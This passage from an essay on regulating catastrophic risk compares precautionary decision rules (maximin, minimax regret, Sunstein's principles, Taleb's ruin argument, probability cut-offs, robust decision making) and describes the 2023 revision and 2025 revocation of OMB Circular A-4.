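Some people conclude that when the probabilities are this unreliable, it is better not to use them. The *maximin* rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own, this can be absurdly cautious. If one option is worth either 7 or 6, and another is worth either 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, even if the second has only a 1% chance of yielding 5.

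The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to certain cases, drawing on the work of John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions:

1. Nobody knows the probabilities, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
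4. Those outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner thinks this rule explains why people buy insurance and that it fits climate change. People can still disagree about whether its conditions are met. A country that needs cheap energy to escape poverty may care a lot about the gains it would give up, so the second condition might fail there but hold in a rich country. If the cautious option could also lead to an unacceptable outcome, there is no acceptable minimum and the rule doesn't apply.

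There is more than one way to be cautious without using probabilities. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would help. The chemical would also do some harm to animals that drink the water. Losing the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. An option's *regret* is the difference between its outcome and the best outcome anyone could have achieved in the same circumstances.

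| | Only treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if the lake is treated. The *minimax regret* rule, which keeps the greatest regret as small as possible, favours treating the lake. Hansson considers maximin the truly precautionary rule, while the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

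Treatment has the higher expected value if there is more than about a 42% chance that only treatment can save the lake, so a rough probability would be enough to decide. Someone who thinks this chance is above 50%, for example, would choose treatment.

### Asking for more than a possibility

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who named probability neglect, argues, much as Manson does, that a strong precautionary principle forbids both regulating and not regulating, because each carries some risk. Defenders answer that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks on each side are rarely equal. The second point is a good one, but it relies on comparing the risks.

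Sunstein proposed several versions of a narrower principle for catastrophic harm. Under the mildest, regulators should consider the expected value of a catastrophe even when it is very unlikely. A stronger version adds a margin of safety, much as homeowners pay more for insurance than their expected loss. Under the strongest, regulators who cannot assign probabilities should try to eliminate the worst case, as long as this doesn't cost too much or create comparable dangers. Opponents can still object to the cost of any of these versions.

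Another way to avoid Manson's catastrophe principle is to require evidence that a threat is plausible. According to the encyclopedia, David Resnik recommends *reasonable* measures against threats that are both plausible and serious. Scientists can judge plausibility by asking, for example, whether the threat fits with what they know, whether anything similar has happened, and how much the hypothesis explains. A plausible threat can still be very unlikely.

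Phillips-Robins replies that any such threshold brings back probabilities. A 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear plant might be acceptable while a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not, and he doesn't see how a regulator could set those limits without numbers. He is right about setting the limits, but a regulator can use a test of plausibility earlier, when deciding which of many alarming stories to investigate.

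### Whether precaution can be consistent

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that no precautionary principle can work as a rule for choosing between actions. He tested a version weak enough that he thought every supporter would accept it. Under this version, if two options could lead to equally bad disasters and one is sufficiently more likely to, people should choose the other, provided the risks aren't negligible. Peterson proved that this rule conflicts with some standard requirements of rational choice if we also assume that a small difference in the chance of disaster can be exactly balanced by a difference in the chance of ordinary benefits.

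In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) accepts that the proof is valid but rejects its assumptions. The proof requires a list of every possible outcome, whereas precaution may matter most when nobody has one. Before scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone, for example, nobody would have listed ozone loss. Boyer-Kassem also thinks the proof begs the question by assuming that ordinary benefits can balance a disaster, because many supporters of precaution deny that they can.

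His other objection is to how Peterson's version counts disasters. Suppose a repair team has two plans for fixing a leaking nuclear plant. The first could kill the team in five separate ways, each with a 5% chance, and the second in only one way, with a 10% chance. Peterson's version compares only the most likely disaster under each plan, so it favours the first, although that plan is far more dangerous overall.

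Peterson answered in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that he could deal with each objection, and Boyer-Kassem replied with *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson strengthened Peterson's result in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*. He replaced the assumption that benefits can exactly balance a greater risk of disaster with a weaker one, that large enough benefits can sometimes make up for a small increase in that risk. Most people seem to accept the weaker assumption, since they support AI research for its benefits even when they know experts have warned of catastrophe.

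Stefánsson considers two ways to stop a precautionary rule from forbidding every slight increase in risk. One is to ignore small *differences* in risk. Suppose a regulator ignores differences below 0.1 percentage points, and three policies offer steadily greater benefits:

| Policy | Risk of catastrophe | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00% | Moderate |
| B | 1.06% | Large |
| C | 1.12% | Very large |

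The regulator prefers B to A and C to B, because each step adds only 0.06 points of risk. But C is 0.12 points riskier than A, so the regulator also prefers A to C. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever policy the regulator picks, it prefers another.

The other way is to ignore any risk below a fixed *level*. Suppose the level is 0.1%, and ten chemicals each have a separate 0.04% chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator who looks at them one at a time will approve all ten. But even if the chemicals don't interact, together they carry a risk of about 0.4%, so a regulator who looked at the whole set would reject it. To be consistent, the regulator would have to consider every chemical anyone might ever submit, all at once.

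Neither result applies to someone who refuses any increase in catastrophic risk, whatever the benefits. Stefánsson finds that position too implausible to discuss seriously. He also grants that his results don't apply when people can't say which outcomes are more likely than others. In a *Comment* on the article, Boyer-Kassem disputes how widely the results apply, drawing on research into how groups combine individual judgments.

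The circular preferences are the more serious problem, because they leave the regulator with no stable choice. The regulator could partly solve the problem with the chemicals by keeping a running total of the risk it has approved and limiting that total. This would require rough estimates of the risks, and a few unimportant chemicals might use up the allowance before a valuable one came along, but the regulator could then withdraw an earlier approval.

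### Absolute limits and repeated risks

The German philosopher Hans Jonas wanted people to give more weight to pessimistic forecasts than to optimistic ones, an approach he called a "heuristic of fear". It is easiest to defend when the fear has good grounds, such as a known mechanism. Critics quoted in the encyclopedia object that anyone who systematically discounts good news will get a distorted picture of the world. One reply is that scientists seek the truth while regulators try to prevent harm. That justifies a cautious decision, but the regulator can make it without altering the forecast. Building the caution into the forecast would prevent others from seeing how much had been added.

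Taleb and colleagues have a different argument for absolute limits. They compare humanity to a gambler who keeps making bets that carry a small chance of losing everything. Each bet may look reasonable, but a gambler who goes on long enough will be ruined. If the risk is 0.1% a year, for instance, the chance of ruin within 1,000 years is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

They conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

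The arithmetic is correct and, like the case of the ten chemicals, gives a good reason not to judge each risk in isolation. But ruin is inevitable only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. If it started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the chance of ruin would never exceed about 18%. Partial measures also help. Cutting a constant risk from 0.1% to 0.01% a year would reduce the chance of ruin over 1,000 years from 63% to under 10%. People can compare that gain with its cost, which they could not do if they treated every risk of ruin as a certainty.

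Taleb and colleagues don't fully follow their own rule. They argue that ruin is infinitely bad, which would make any probability of it above zero very worrying. Yet they also write that a rise in that probability from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ would not be very worrying.

Both approaches have trouble when a precaution could itself be catastrophic. Stefánsson's example is solar geoengineering, the cooling by reflected sunlight that Weitzman wanted scientists to research. It might prevent a climate catastrophe or cause some other disaster. Jonas's approach offers no answer if both fears are well founded. Taleb and colleagues argue that doubts about climate models are a reason for more caution, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. The same reasoning applies to doubts about geoengineering, so their argument counts against both using it and doing without it. Someone has to judge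 which danger is greater, even if they can only say that one seems more likely than the other.

Their distinction between local and global harm works better. It explains why they treat genetically modified crops, which can spread and breed with wild plants, more strictly than small amounts of nuclear power, where an accident would stay fairly local. If a ban on such crops led to a poor harvest in one country, other countries could send food. The argument then depends on whether a modified crop could cause irreversible worldwide harm, which biologists can investigate.

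### Probability cut-offs and robust plans

Regulators commonly disregard risks below some level, which lawyers call *de minimis*. For chemicals that may cause cancer, American agencies have often set that level at a lifetime risk of about one in a million. Phillips-Robins adds that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero.

Ignoring risks below a cut-off saves time, but a cut-off designed for cancer risks is poorly suited to catastrophes. If 1,000 people live near a factory and each has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from its emissions, the expected number of deaths is 0.001. If all 8 billion people face a one-in-a-million chance of dying together, the expected number is 8,000. An agency would also struggle to show that a catastrophic risk is below one in a million, because the chance that its own analysis is flawed may add more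 than that to the risk.

In *robust decision making*, a method developed largely at RAND, analysts use a computer model to test a proposed policy against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, rather than committing to one set of probabilities. They look for the conditions in which the policy fails, then change it or add a backup plan. They aim for a policy that does acceptably well in most of these futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

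RAND tried this with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California. Nobody could say how much climate change would reduce local rainfall. The agency's existing plan did well in many futures but became expensive if the region got much drier, less water soaked into the ground, and imports from elsewhere in the state fell. Saving more water early on, and adding other measures later if supplies ran low, made the plan much less vulnerable. The agency had to agree on what counted as failure but could do the analysis without first agreeing on a forecast.

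The method is less useful for a danger that nobody has put into the model. If every affordable policy fails in some futures, people still have to decide which of those futures to worry about most, and that again requires at least rough probabilities.

### Numbers with written reasons

People who favour such methods often say that policymakers face *deep uncertainty*, meaning that nobody can put a meaningful probability on the outcomes. In 1937, the economist John Maynard Keynes thought this was true of the price of copper twenty years later. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King say the same of catastrophic pandemics and nuclear annihilation, which they think people can discuss "only in terms of stories".

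Phillips-Robins considers deep uncertainty an incoherent idea for policymakers. People who claim they can't put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway still take the train, so they must think an attack very unlikely. A government can't refuse to choose a climate policy the way a person can refuse a bet on some strange event, because doing nothing is also a choice. Price makes a similar point about the shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had to judge the danger without large statistical trials.

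Governments can't avoid acting on uncertain risks, but that doesn't mean they have usable probabilities. Someone might take the subway whether they think the chance of an attack is one in a million or one in a billion. If a danger could kill everyone, the choice of policy might depend on which of those figures is used.

Phillips-Robins's practical objections to precaution are stronger. If there is a 0.001% chance that trials of a heart drug missed a serious long-term danger, maximin requires a regulator to reject the drug even if it would save thousands of lives. Maximin also can't identify the best policy against pandemics, because no policy removes the worst case. A looser precautionary principle doesn't settle which precautions to take, which is the flaw Turner and Hartzell found.

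He doesn't think agencies should trust the numbers alone, either, because of the problem of fanaticism. An agency whose case depends on a tiny, uncertain chance of preventing extinction should also explain in words why its policy is likely to help. The more extraordinary the claimed benefit, he argues, the more likely the analysts are to have made a mistake.

Phillips-Robins proposed adding these requirements to Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for analysing regulations. The circular covers only formal rules, so he also wanted agencies to keep a list of the catastrophic risks relevant to their work. They would report every year on how likely and serious each risk is and what they plan to do about it. Outsiders can criticise reasons that are written down. For example, an opponent who can't judge whether a risk is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ may still notice that the agency has ignored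 a cheaper remedy.

### What happened to Circular A-4

The Office of Management and Budget replaced the 2003 version of Circular A-4 in November 2023, after public comment and outside review (*Issuance of Revised OMB Circular No. A-4*, 2023). According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025.

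The new version didn't last long. In an executive order, the White House (2025) told the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the old one, which the office did in February 2025. Agencies went back to instructions written nearly two decades before Phillips-Robins made his proposal.

Other changes may matter more than the circular's wording. The same order introduced a ten-for-one rule, which requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations to eliminate for each new one. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that the administration has in effect stopped comparing benefits with costs and now compares only costs with cost savings. A rule against catastrophe would do badly on that comparison, which leaves out its main benefit, the harm it prevents. The Cato Institute also describes an October 2025 memo that set a presumptive 14-day limit for reviewing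 repeals of rules that agencies consider plainly unlawful. The memo also dropped requirements for analysis of those repeals, so an agency could remove such a rule without estimating how much danger it had prevented.

### What would reopen each decision

These approaches differ in how much people need to know before acting and in what could later change their minds.

| Approach | Evidence needed | What would reopen the decision |
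|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis with an allowance for error and written reasons | Rough probabilities, costs, and the chance that the analysis is wrong | A flaw in the analysis, better evidence of the risk, or a cheaper remedy |
| Gardiner's restricted maximin | A realistic threat, no reliable probabilities, and an acceptable alternative | Reliable probabilities, or evidence that caution gives up something important |
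| Sunstein's principle in its strongest form | A possible catastrophe with unknown probability, and a bearable cost of prevention | A usable probability, a higher cost, or a comparable danger in the remedy |
| Jonas's priority for fear | Good grounds for a pessimistic forecast | Evidence against the forecast, or an equally well-grounded fear of the remedy |
| Taleb and colleagues' ban on ruin | A way for irreversible harm to spread worldwide | Evidence that the harm would stay local or that people could reverse it |
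| Probability cut-off | An estimate reliable enough to place the risk above or below the line | A new estimate, or other small risks that add up |
| Robust decision making | A model, a wide range of futures, and a definition of failure | Signs that a future in which the plan fails is approaching, or a danger missing from the model |

The cost of the remedy does not affect the decision at two of these extremes. Taleb and colleagues' ban requires a government to prevent a risk of ruin, however much that costs. An agency that applies a strict cut-off ignores a risk just below it, even if removing the danger would cost almost nothing.
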